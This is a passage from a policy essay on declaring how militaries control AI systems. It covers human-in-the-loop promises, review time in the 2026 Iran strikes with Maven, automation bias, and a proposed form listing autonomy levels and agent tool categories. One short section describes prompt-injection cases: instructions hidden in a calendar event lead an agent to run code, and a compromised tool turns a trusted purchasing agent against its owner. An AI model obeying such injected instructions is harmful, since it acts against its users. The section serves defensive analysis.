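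Two accurate entries could still describe control that a supervisor can't exercise in practice. Suppose a supervisor watches a drone over a link that delays every signal by two seconds. The drone displays its target and fires five seconds later. The picture takes two seconds to arrive and a command to stop takes two seconds to get back, so the supervisor has one second to look, decide and press a button. If the supervisor is watching six drones, they may be looking at another drone's screen during that second.

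Information matters as much as time. An officer who approves each strike might see live video, a satellite photograph from last year, or only coordinates and a percentage. When a commander approves strikes in advance, the information goes out of date while the system runs. The commander may have good reason at noon to think that a valley contains no civilians, but no longer have good reason to think so by four o'clock.

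The person also needs the authority to refuse. If officers have to justify refusals in writing but not approvals, refusals will probably be rare. It also matters whether a refusal is final or the next shift can reverse it.

Supervision also depends on a working radio link. If an enemy jams it, the drone might fly home, circle until contact returns, or continue its mission. If the drone continues, it is in effect unsupervised, though the army's declaration has not changed. Few armies would voluntarily disclose which of these their drones do.

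### What governments have already declared

Most official statements about human control concern nuclear weapons. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States similarly promised "human control and involvement" in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

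Presidents Biden and Xi made a shorter statement in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement.

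In September 2026 the Chinese account of Xi's visit to Washington, which Lonergan quotes, included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

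| Statement | Whom it commits | What it covers | What it does not define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statements, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing leaders and to carrying out their decisions | Which actions are "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Control", or anything that happens before the decision |
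| Chinese account, September 2026 | China | All AI | "Control" |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | United States and China, if both see it as he does | Military decisions that AI makes | "Involved" and "major" |

None of these statements is legally binding, so "commits" here means that a government would be embarrassed to be caught doing the opposite. The statements also become vaguer as they cover more. The difference between the first two rows matters most for AI. Suppose a country's warning software reports that missiles are on their way, recommends a response and leaves the president three minutes to choose. If the president then gives the order, a person has made the decision, which is all that the 2024 statement requires. The 2022 promises also require a person to be involved in producing the warning, because it informs the president's decision.

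British minister Luke Pollard has since used narrower language. He said the government would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*. The three-minute example would be compatible with that wording, but not with the British promise of 2022.

Both 2022 documents also promise procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do. The American review adds that the United States does not rely on launching its missiles while under attack, though it keeps the ability to do so. These passages come closest to describing how good the human control would be, but they are separate from the promise to keep a human in the loop, and they don't specify how many minutes leaders would have.

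Bessent's wording is harder to apply. The first half seems to cover every military decision, and the second implies that AI may be autonomous in small ones. The ship's gun in the first table would conflict with the first half, unless an officer who can only switch it off counts as "involved". The question is practical because CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) pointed out that shipboard defences in both countries, unlike their nuclear command systems, did not require a human decision.

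No outsider can check any of these promises. The *Nuclear Posture Review* mentions, in the same passage, that the United States normally keeps only one warhead on each of its land-based missiles. While New START inspections were running, Russian inspectors could choose one of those missiles and count its warheads. An inspector visiting a command post would see officers at their desks but could not tell whether they would overrule what their screens showed. In November 2025, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin suggested in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the nuclear statement.

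A rival fills gaps in a declaration with its own assumptions. The CNAS essay reports conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, who regarded the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiated limits on autonomous weapons. Readers who hold that view will probably not find a promise of "human control" more convincing.

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that nobody has defined the phrase and that the department can rewrite the rule without a vote in Congress. The vagueness is partly deliberate. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains that such terms let armies focus on human judgement without requiring control over every action on the battlefield.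 A crew defending a ship and a staff planning an air campaign need different rules, but a declaration that said "appropriate" would cover both, along with all four arrangements in the first table, without distinguishing between them.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best public test of what "in the loop" means in practice. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. Just Security, a website on national security law, describes this as ten times the number that the military could process before Maven. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's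 *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that the total exceeded 13,000 within 38 days.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, in effect made a public declaration of how people control the system. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and said that AI could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. At a later Pentagon briefing, he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Taken literally, the first promise means that humans approve each action.

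How long did each approval take? A day has 86,400 seconds, so the answer depends on how many people were reviewing targets at once:

| People reviewing at the same time, all day | Average time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

If every target needed two reviewers, these times would halve. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which would have given a single reviewer about four minutes for each.

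Outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is most accurate. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but most of them presumably do not approve strikes. Staff may have reviewed many of the first day's targets long before the war, in which case the table understates the time they had. But targets that come up during a campaign tend to arrive in bursts, which leaves the people on duty much less time than the average.

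A commentary for RUSI argues that the campaign compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". The arithmetic cannot confirm this, since 29 minutes could be enough to examine a building carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

The RUSI commentary also contrasts the campaign with pre-delegation, in which leaders decide beforehand what their subordinates may do. A commander who spent two hours deciding which kinds of target a drone may attack could have thought harder than an officer who approved each target in 86 seconds. In some cases, advance approval would therefore involve more judgement than approval of each action, even though the latter looks like the strictest of the four arrangements.

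American legislators had trouble finding out what the label meant. After the first strikes, Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether people review what the AI produces and "at what point", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not know enough about the Pentagon's use of AI to tell whether a person always approved strikes. A Chinese reader of Cooper's promise would presumably know even less about how people control the system.

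### Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. It also found that the site got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

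Officials told reporters that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

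These replies may all be true, in which case a person approved the strike and Cooper's description was accurate, but the person had a wrong map. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. There was no AI on board, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Full human control can fail badly when people are rushed or misinformed, so a declaration that states only that a person decides omits the conditions under which people decide well.

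### Do people correct the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, even when there is evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. The volunteers who worked without the computer monitored the instruments better. Those who had it tended to miss events that it failed to mention, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

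In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe a larger experiment with a military theme. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Human approval of an AI's advice may therefore be a stronger or weaker check depending on how much the person knows about AI. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so trained officers could respond quite differently.

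There is less evidence from actual operations. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* quotes a commentator who says Israeli operators in Gaza accepted their software's recommendations "pretty uncritically" after some tests of its margin of error. The article also observes that people now blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the American military's early use of Maven in Somalia, found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians. Its headline refers to increased harm, but an increase alone would not show that Maven caused it.

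Two reviewers can both count as a human in the loop and catch very different numbers of errors. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reports that in the American military's tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. If the software proposed 1,000 objects and got 400 of them wrong, a reviewer who approved everything would let through all 400 errors. A reviewer who examined each object afresh with an analyst's usual accuracy would let through 16% of the errors, or 64, and would also reject 96 of the 600 correct identifications.

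This calculation is only an illustration, because its figures are two years old and telling a truck from a tree is easier than deciding whether a building is a lawful target. It also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. This assumption may have failed at Minab, because a reviewer who checks a target on the same outdated map as the software will make the same mistake, however long the review lasts.

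### Would a second field help?

The label would inform a rival more if a second entry described the conditions of control, most obviously review time. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress to require a person to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", according to the group's account of the letter. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough as AI takes on more of the work.

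An exact number of seconds would be an unwise thing to give an enemy, so the owner would choose a band for the shortest time that its rules allow a reviewer:

- no fixed minimum
- less than one minute
- one to ten minutes
- ten minutes to one hour
- more than one hour

The clock would start when the target appears on the reviewer's screen and stop when the reviewer approves it. For a supervised system, it would measure the time between the alert and the last moment at which a stop command could still work. In the earlier slow-link example, the accurate entry would be "less than one minute", which would give readers good reason to doubt the supervision. Defensive fire would need a separate entry, because a crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds.

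Bands would distinguish cases that the label groups together. A reviewer working alone on Maven's first day would have fallen in the second or third band at best, depending on how evenly the targets arrived, whereas the twenty reviewers could have met a ten-minute minimum. The owner's software could log both times, so the owner could at least check whether its own declaration was true.

A rival could also compare the band with the pace of a campaign, much as RUSI compared Russia's troop and equipment numbers before Zapad. With a ten-minute minimum, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take about 167 hours of work, or seven people working around the clock. A one-hour minimum would take 42 people. The comparison might show that a small force with a handful of trained reviewers could not meet the minimum it declared, but it would not help verify a claim by the American military, which should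 be able to find 42 qualified people among Maven's 100,000 users.

A time band's main weakness is that it measures how long a person could look, and people under pressure may not use the time. It would also have done little about a wrong map. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would address this problem more directly by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A declaration could include a yes-or-no entry on whether someone checks each target against a source that the software did not use. Such sources may become hard to find as AI prepares more of an army's intelligence, but while they exist, this entry is probably more useful than the time band, and it reveals less to an enemy.

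Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State Department and the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He had in mind armies that repeat their mistakes because they never study them. An entry on whether a government reviews its own strikes would also matter to a rival, because a government that doesn't may not know a malfunction has occurred, and so could not report it through an incident channel.

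If there were room for only one more entry, the independent check would be the better choice for targeting software such as Maven. The time band would be better for drones and other supervised systems, where the question is whether a person could step in at all. Armies could shorten the minimum time as quickly as they could change an autonomy level. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes an expert, Tsotniashvili, who warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise the Pentagon's own directives. New START required notification within five days when an entry changed, but a government would have the least reason to report the most alarming changes, such as cutting its review time from an hour to a minute.

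## Declaring categories of tools, with a specimen declaration

The autonomy and human-control fields record who decides, and a third field would record what the AI system can act on. An officer with one minute to stop a system has much less to worry about if it can only edit files than if it can fly drones.

### What a tool does for an agent

A tool is a function that a model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. A language model can draft an email on its own, but it needs an email tool to send one. The model writes a request with the tool's name and details such as the address and text, and ordinary software carries it out.

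Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, its ability to pursue complicated goals depends largely on the model, and the range of actions it can take depends on its tools. A badly behaved model that can only analyse data could deceive its user, but it could not delete a database or move money itself. Stein surveyed 177,436 publicly available tools and found that the share of use involving tools that change things, for example by editing files or steering drones, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures come from downloads of civilian tools, so they show a trend in the technology but not how armies use it.

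Tools are also easier to declare than abilities. Shoker and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 workshop proceedings that a model's abilities are not obvious once its developer has trained it. Testers often discover new ones later. But an army can list its system's tools exactly, because somebody had to connect them.

The model still matters, much more for some tools than for others. A tool that looks up a part number does the same thing whichever model calls it. Given a tool for running code, a weak model might tidy a spreadsheet, while a strong one might break into a network.

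### Eight questions, three systems

Civilian software already uses yes-or-no labels for tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), the main open standard for connecting models to tools, has four, which record whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it reaches outside a closed environment. Programs use them mainly to help decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The labels are too general to be useful to a rival army, because deleting a file and firing a missile would both be labelled destructive.

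Eight questions would suit a military exchange better. Three hypothetical systems can serve as test cases. A logistics assistant checks stocks of spare parts, updates orders and emails depots. A targeting aid reads intelligence reports, adds candidates to a list and sends options to a commander. A cyber agent breaks into enemy networks.

| Category | "Yes" if the system can | Logistics assistant | Targeting aid | Cyber agent |
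|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stored data | look things up in files or databases | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing to stored data | change or delete them | yes | yes | yes |
| Sending messages | send text or files to people or other systems | yes | yes | yes |
| Running code | write a program and run it | no | no | yes |
| Acting on outside networks | change something on a network without its operator's permission | no | no | yes |
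| Tasking sensors | tell a camera, radar or satellite where to look | no | no | no |
| Directing vehicles | launch, steer or recall them | no | no | no |
| Releasing weapons | fire, drop or detonate them | no | no | no |

The categories distinguish the cyber agent from the other tools. The words "without its operator's permission" are needed because the logistics assistant may order parts through a supplier's website, which is also an outside network. An agent that only defended its own army's computers would differ from the attacking agent only in its answer in that row.

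The logistics assistant and the targeting aid have identical answers in the tool field, although a neighbour would care far more about the targeting aid. They use data and messages for different purposes, which a list of tools doesn't record. On the five-step autonomy scale, the targeting aid would get a 2 for choosing a target, and the logistics assistant would get three dashes because it has no targets. A declaration therefore needs the autonomy table beside the tool field, and probably a few words on the system's purpose.

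Stein would group sensor tools with tools for reading data. A military exchange should put them in a separate category, because a radar drone that starts flying along a border can alarm the neighbours even if it only collects information.

### A harmless tool that reaches a dangerous one

Suppose the logistics assistant can change a delivery schedule, and a separate program reads that schedule every ten minutes and sends out driverless trucks. The assistant has no tool for driving, but a wrong entry could put a truck on a road beside a disputed border.

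Cyber security agencies worry about the same thing in civilian systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

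Researchers have demonstrated a shorter chain, according to the Model Context Protocol. They hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. An agent read the event with its calendar tool, then used a separate tool to run code on the user's computer. By itself, a calendar is probably the safest tool on any list.

One rule could cover all of these cases. A system would get a "yes" if its output, or the output of any agent it creates, can trigger the action without a person deciding in between. The logistics assistant would get a "yes" for directing vehicles, with the note "through another system". If a dispatcher had to approve each departure, the assistant would get a "no".

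The rule could cover too many systems. If every system passes work automatically to two others, one system can reach 14 others within three steps. In a closely connected force, the answer to most questions might be "yes" for most systems, and the field would no longer distinguish them. The rule also relies on the person in the chain doing more than clicking "approve".

The answer can also change even if nobody changes the system. If another team connected the truck program to the schedule in March, the assistant's January declaration would become false, and its owner might not notice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in July that interactions between agents make it harder to keep them visible and accountable. An owner would have to record which programs act on a system's output as well as which tools the system has.

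Running code is the most awkward category to declare, because code can replace many other tools. Stein's example is ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's password, or through code with an access key. Removing the dedicated tool would leave the other two routes open. An agent that can run code on a computer connected to the drones' control server can probably direct the drones, even if none of its listed tools is for that purpose. Its owner should answer "no" to directing vehicles only if something outside the model, such as a separate network, blocks the route.

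### What is already public

No government publishes answers to such questions about its military systems. The nearest civilian equivalent is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used commercial agents, including what each can act on and which actions need the user's approval. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it lists files, typed commands and anything connected through the Model Context Protocol. From that entry, a reader could answer "yes" to reading, writing and running code, but the other five answers depend on what the user connects.

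The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and the gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 entries were blank. They included only publicly available products, which rules out military systems. They described the most capable version a customer could set up, so the index does not show how any particular customer uses an agent.

Developers' own descriptions can be more detailed, but they are rare. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, rather than cards for the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues could report that ChatGPT Agent works on a remote computer with a browser and a command line, that the command line has limited network access, and that the agent needs approval for steps such as paying. The eight categories need about this much detail. However, customers can change such settings. HubSpot's business agents ask for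 approval by default, but a customer can let them run in the background without it.

Official inventories of government AI mostly leave out the armed forces. A 2024 White House budget office memorandum, M-24-10, required federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, but it exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems but does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. The American lists mainly describe a system's purpose and stage of development, so a military list in the same format would reveal little about tools.

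The most specific public conditions for military use in 2026 came from a company, OpenAI. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which covers classified networks, it promised that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would control the safety software around them, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved. Executive Gov lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions without human approval. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the department may otherwise use the models for lawful purposes. OpenAI says it can check compliance with the red lines using classifiers, programs that detect forbidden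 uses.

These conditions cover only part of one of the eight questions, the one on weapons. An outsider cannot tell whether the models can search intelligence databases, task a satellite or run code. The red line on weapons also seems to allow a model that proposes targets to an officer. Under the cloud-only condition, a model in a data centre could still direct a drone over a radio link. The condition does rule out some uses, because the model would lose control of the drone if an enemy jammed the link. OpenAI also relies on its safety software, the contract and existing law to keep its models out of autonomous weapons.

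The department has given much less detail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the department "agrees with these principles", according to Executive Gov. Most public information about its contracts comes from a lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reported in September, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, that The Intercept had obtained more than 400 pages on deals with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. Each deal was worth up to $200 million. Of the contracts for classified networks, only OpenAI's had been released by then, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others.

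Even the text of the OpenAI contract is in dispute. One document contains a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the clause (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. A rival relying on leaks and lawsuits would not know which version to believe, but a formal declaration would at least commit the government to one.

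### One declaration, filled in

Suppose a state flies armed patrol drones off its coast. One AI agent plans their routes, examines the video and proposes boats to strike. An officer approves each strike, and the agent passes the approved target to a separate program that fires the missile. The state's entry for this system might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | One deployment configuration in service, in the most permissive mode its owner allows |
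| Purpose | Armed patrol at sea |
| Moving | Step 4 now, 4 tested; advance approval, then supervision with power to stop |
| Finding possible targets | Step 4 now, 4 tested; supervision with power to stop |
| Choosing a target | Step 2 now, W tested; approval of each action |
| Striking | Step 3 now, W tested; approval of each action |
| Shortest review time | One to ten minutes |
| Reading stored data | Yes |
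| Writing to stored data | Yes |
| Sending messages | Yes |
| Running code | No |
| Acting on outside networks | No |
| Tasking sensors | Yes |
| Directing vehicles | Yes |
| Releasing weapons | Yes, through another system |
| Updates | In full every six months; within five days if an entry changes |
| Left out | Model, supplier, version, numbers, location, rules of engagement |

A neighbour could learn from this that the drones choose their own routes within limits, that the agent only suggests targets, and that once an officer has approved a target, no other person has to act before the missile launches. Without the rule about other systems, the owner could have answered "no" to releasing weapons, because a different program does the firing.

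W marks a field that the owner has withheld, a case that New START's marks for missing data did not cover. Here the owner has withheld how much freedom it has tested for choosing and striking targets. A sensible way to read such a gap comes from the Model Context Protocol, under which software is supposed to assume the worst about an unlabeled tool, for example that it can destroy things. If both governments agreed to read a W as a 5, an owner whose tests had been more cautious would have a reason to fill in the field.

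The update intervals come from New START and would be manageable, because most software updates would not change any entry. An army with 200 such systems, each changing one entry a year, would send about four notifications a week. It could automate some of this work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program that supplies tools can notify connected software when its list of tools changes, and a similar message could alert the staff who keep the army's declarations. But the message would not show that somebody had connected a new program to the system's output.

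The entry gives no numbers, so it could cover six drones or six thousand. Omitting the supplier matters less. OpenAI has agreements with the Pentagon for both unclassified and classified work, so a rival could not work out what a system does from the company's name. Omitting the model is harder to defend, because the table would not change if a developer supplied a version that hardly ever refused an order. The entry also omits the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, although the rows on choosing and striking targets give a rough idea of who applies them.

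Two officers might still fill in the form differently for the same system. Staufer and colleagues had a second person review every entry in their index and had to settle disagreements over 37 of the 1,350, or about 3%. That low rate is encouraging, but the reviewers could see the first answer, and they were not working for rival governments. Before exchanging real declarations, the United States and China could each fill in the form for the same ten invented systems and compare the results. Wherever their answers differed, the definitions would need more work, and neither side would have disclosed anything about its own forces.

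## What a declaration would give away

A real entry, unlike a practice entry for an invented system, would give a rival useful information. Governments often refuse to share military data for this reason, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have made the argument explicit.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Arms races are so expensive that rivals should gain from agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. The explanation has four steps:

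1. A state will accept limits only if it would probably catch its rival cheating.
2. Satellites and spies sometimes give it enough evidence. Otherwise the rival has to open up, for example by admitting inspectors or reporting on its own forces.
3. Openness exposes other things too. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it, and the reader of a report may work out facts that its writer left out.
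4. A rival that learned enough might prefer to exploit the information rather than keep the agreement. A state that fears this will refuse to open up.

An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state disclosing information. This is the transparency–security trade-off. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

This can happen in a simplified version of their model with invented numbers. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. The cheater would gain 70 from success and lose 10 if the agreement ended. Before counting that loss, cheating gains 6 on average (0.1 × 70 − 1), so the rival must find out at least 60% of the time to deter it. A successful programme reveals itself, which covers 10 of the 60 percentage points. To supply the other 50, monitoring must catch about 56% of the programmes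 that have not yet succeeded (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The two sides can therefore agree if the state could safely allow monitoring that catches up to 70% of those programmes, but not if it could safely allow only 40%.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases. In one, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had concealed weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

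Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", a shortage that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it.

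The trade-off became milder in one Cold War case. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials also devised a sensor for a factory exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

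The trade-off is partly a political judgement. Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections after concluding that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. An army that calls an AI entry too dangerous to share may be hiding a system that works badly, much as the Soviet generals hid waste.

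The argument is also about limits on weapons, but an exchange of AI declarations would limit nothing. With no limit to verify, two governments might accept much less openness. The danger in the third step still remains, and Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports among the forms of openness that can cause it.

Software worsens the trade-off between transparency and security in one respect, because a technology that resembles its civilian versions takes more intrusive checks to monitor. For this reason, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that controls on developing superintelligence are more likely to succeed, and could work without an ideal balance between transparency and security.

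### What each field would reveal

In the specimen declaration for the armed patrol drone, the human-control field is probably the most sensitive. If an officer has to approve each strike, an enemy could infer that there is a delay between finding a boat and firing at it, and that the drone depends on communications with the officer. The enemy could also use the review-time band to estimate the delay. Some of this is already public. Admiral Cooper's promise during the Iran campaign, for example, revealed that American strikes involved a human step, but not how long it took.

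The autonomy field can reveal a weakness or a strength. A 2 for choosing a target suggests that the system depends on a person, while a 4 suggests that it could carry on alone within its preset limits. The "tested" number is more sensitive than the current one because a rival could use it to prepare for a wartime mode it has never seen.

Withholding the number also has a drawback, because under the rule suggested earlier both sides would read a W as a 5, whatever the reason for it. Iraq's case shows that a government may refuse access for reasons unrelated to the weapons in question. The rule is defensible only because both governments would agree to it beforehand, so neither would need to guess why the other had withheld a number.

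In the tool categories, a "yes" for reading stored data or tasking sensors shows that the agent's decisions depend partly on outside information, which somebody might corrupt. The entry does not name the database or the sensor, so it reveals a kind of weakness but not how to reach it. Other entries, such as a "yes" for directing vehicles, reveal almost nothing, because anyone watching the patrol drones would already know that something directs them.

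Changes to a declaration could reveal more than its entries. If a "no" for releasing weapons becomes a "yes", the owner has probably finished an upgrade. If thirty systems move from 2 to 4 in one week, the owner may be preparing an operation. Most weeks would bring only a few notices, so a rival could spot a sudden burst without studying the individual notices. Daley similarly argues that a series of harmless-looking reports on AI model training could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

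Such a burst of notices would be the most valuable part of the exchange to a state that fears an attack, and the most damaging to a state planning a surprise, even a defensive one. No wording of the form can give the first state its warning without revealing the second state's secret, because they are the same fact.

### Twelve bits

An entry seems too small to give much away. With five autonomy levels, four human-control arrangements and eight yes-or-no questions about tools, there are 5 × 4 × 2⁸ = 5,120 possible entries. An entry therefore contains at most 12.3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is less than a computer normally uses to store two letters.

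The specimen is longer. It gives a current step, a tested step and an arrangement for each of four functions, plus a band for review time. If the tested step is never lower than the current one, there are about 16.6 billion possible entries, not counting withheld fields and combined arrangements, so one entry fits in 34 bits. Two hundred such entries would take up about as much storage as a paragraph of text.

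The real figure is lower, since many combinations are implausible and a rival could guess some answers in advance. But the count is a poor measure of the danger because it gives every bit the same weight. Between the wars, the Admiralty's secret was roughly one bit long, namely whether certain stocks were adequate. British officials thought that revealing the answer would also lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. For the patrol drone, whether a person approves each strike probably matters more than all eight tool entries together.

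The count also leaves out what the rival already knows. Suppose satellite images show the same type of drone at six bases, and only one base has a new operations building with staff arriving for every shift. The declaration gives no locations, but it says that one configuration needs an officer to approve every strike. An analyst who combined the images with the declaration could make a good guess about which base flies that configuration. The Congressional Research Service describes this as ordinary work, in which analysts combine sources to resolve ambiguities and build a broader picture.

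A declaration can also become more revealing with age. Daley warns that a state has to consider what a rival may infer from stored data with future analytical tools. Software in 2030 might match an entry from 2027 to old satellite images and purchase records, and the government could not take the entry back.

### Ways to hide more

New START left out whole subjects and rounded the coordinates of missile silos. An AI exchange could use similar devices, but each would also remove something that the rival wanted to know:

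| Device | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping systems | Which system has a particular weakness | The rival cannot tell how a given drone behaves |
| Delaying reports | The timing of upgrades and operations | Warning arrives late or not at all |
| Telling only the rival | Secrets from other countries | Allies and the public cannot compare the entries with what they know |
| Reporting ranges | Exact numbers | Changes within a range disappear |
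| Declaring doctrine | Nearly everything about individual systems | The rival does not know which systems follow it |

Suppose a navy reports on 40 kinds of armed drone as a group, saying that software chooses the target in 10 of them without naming which. If each kind were equally common, a captain who met one of the drones would know only that there was roughly a one-in-four chance it was choosing its own targets. That may be enough for officials judging the navy's general direction, but it would be little help to the captain.

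Delaying reports would weaken the warning more. If the navy reported changes only in its six-monthly updates, the rival would learn of a change made on a random date three months late on average, instead of within five days. The navy could switch all its drones to a higher step in January, fight a war in February and report the change in June. A delay of a few weeks might hide the schedule of routine upgrades, but any delay long enough to hide an operation would also remove the warning.

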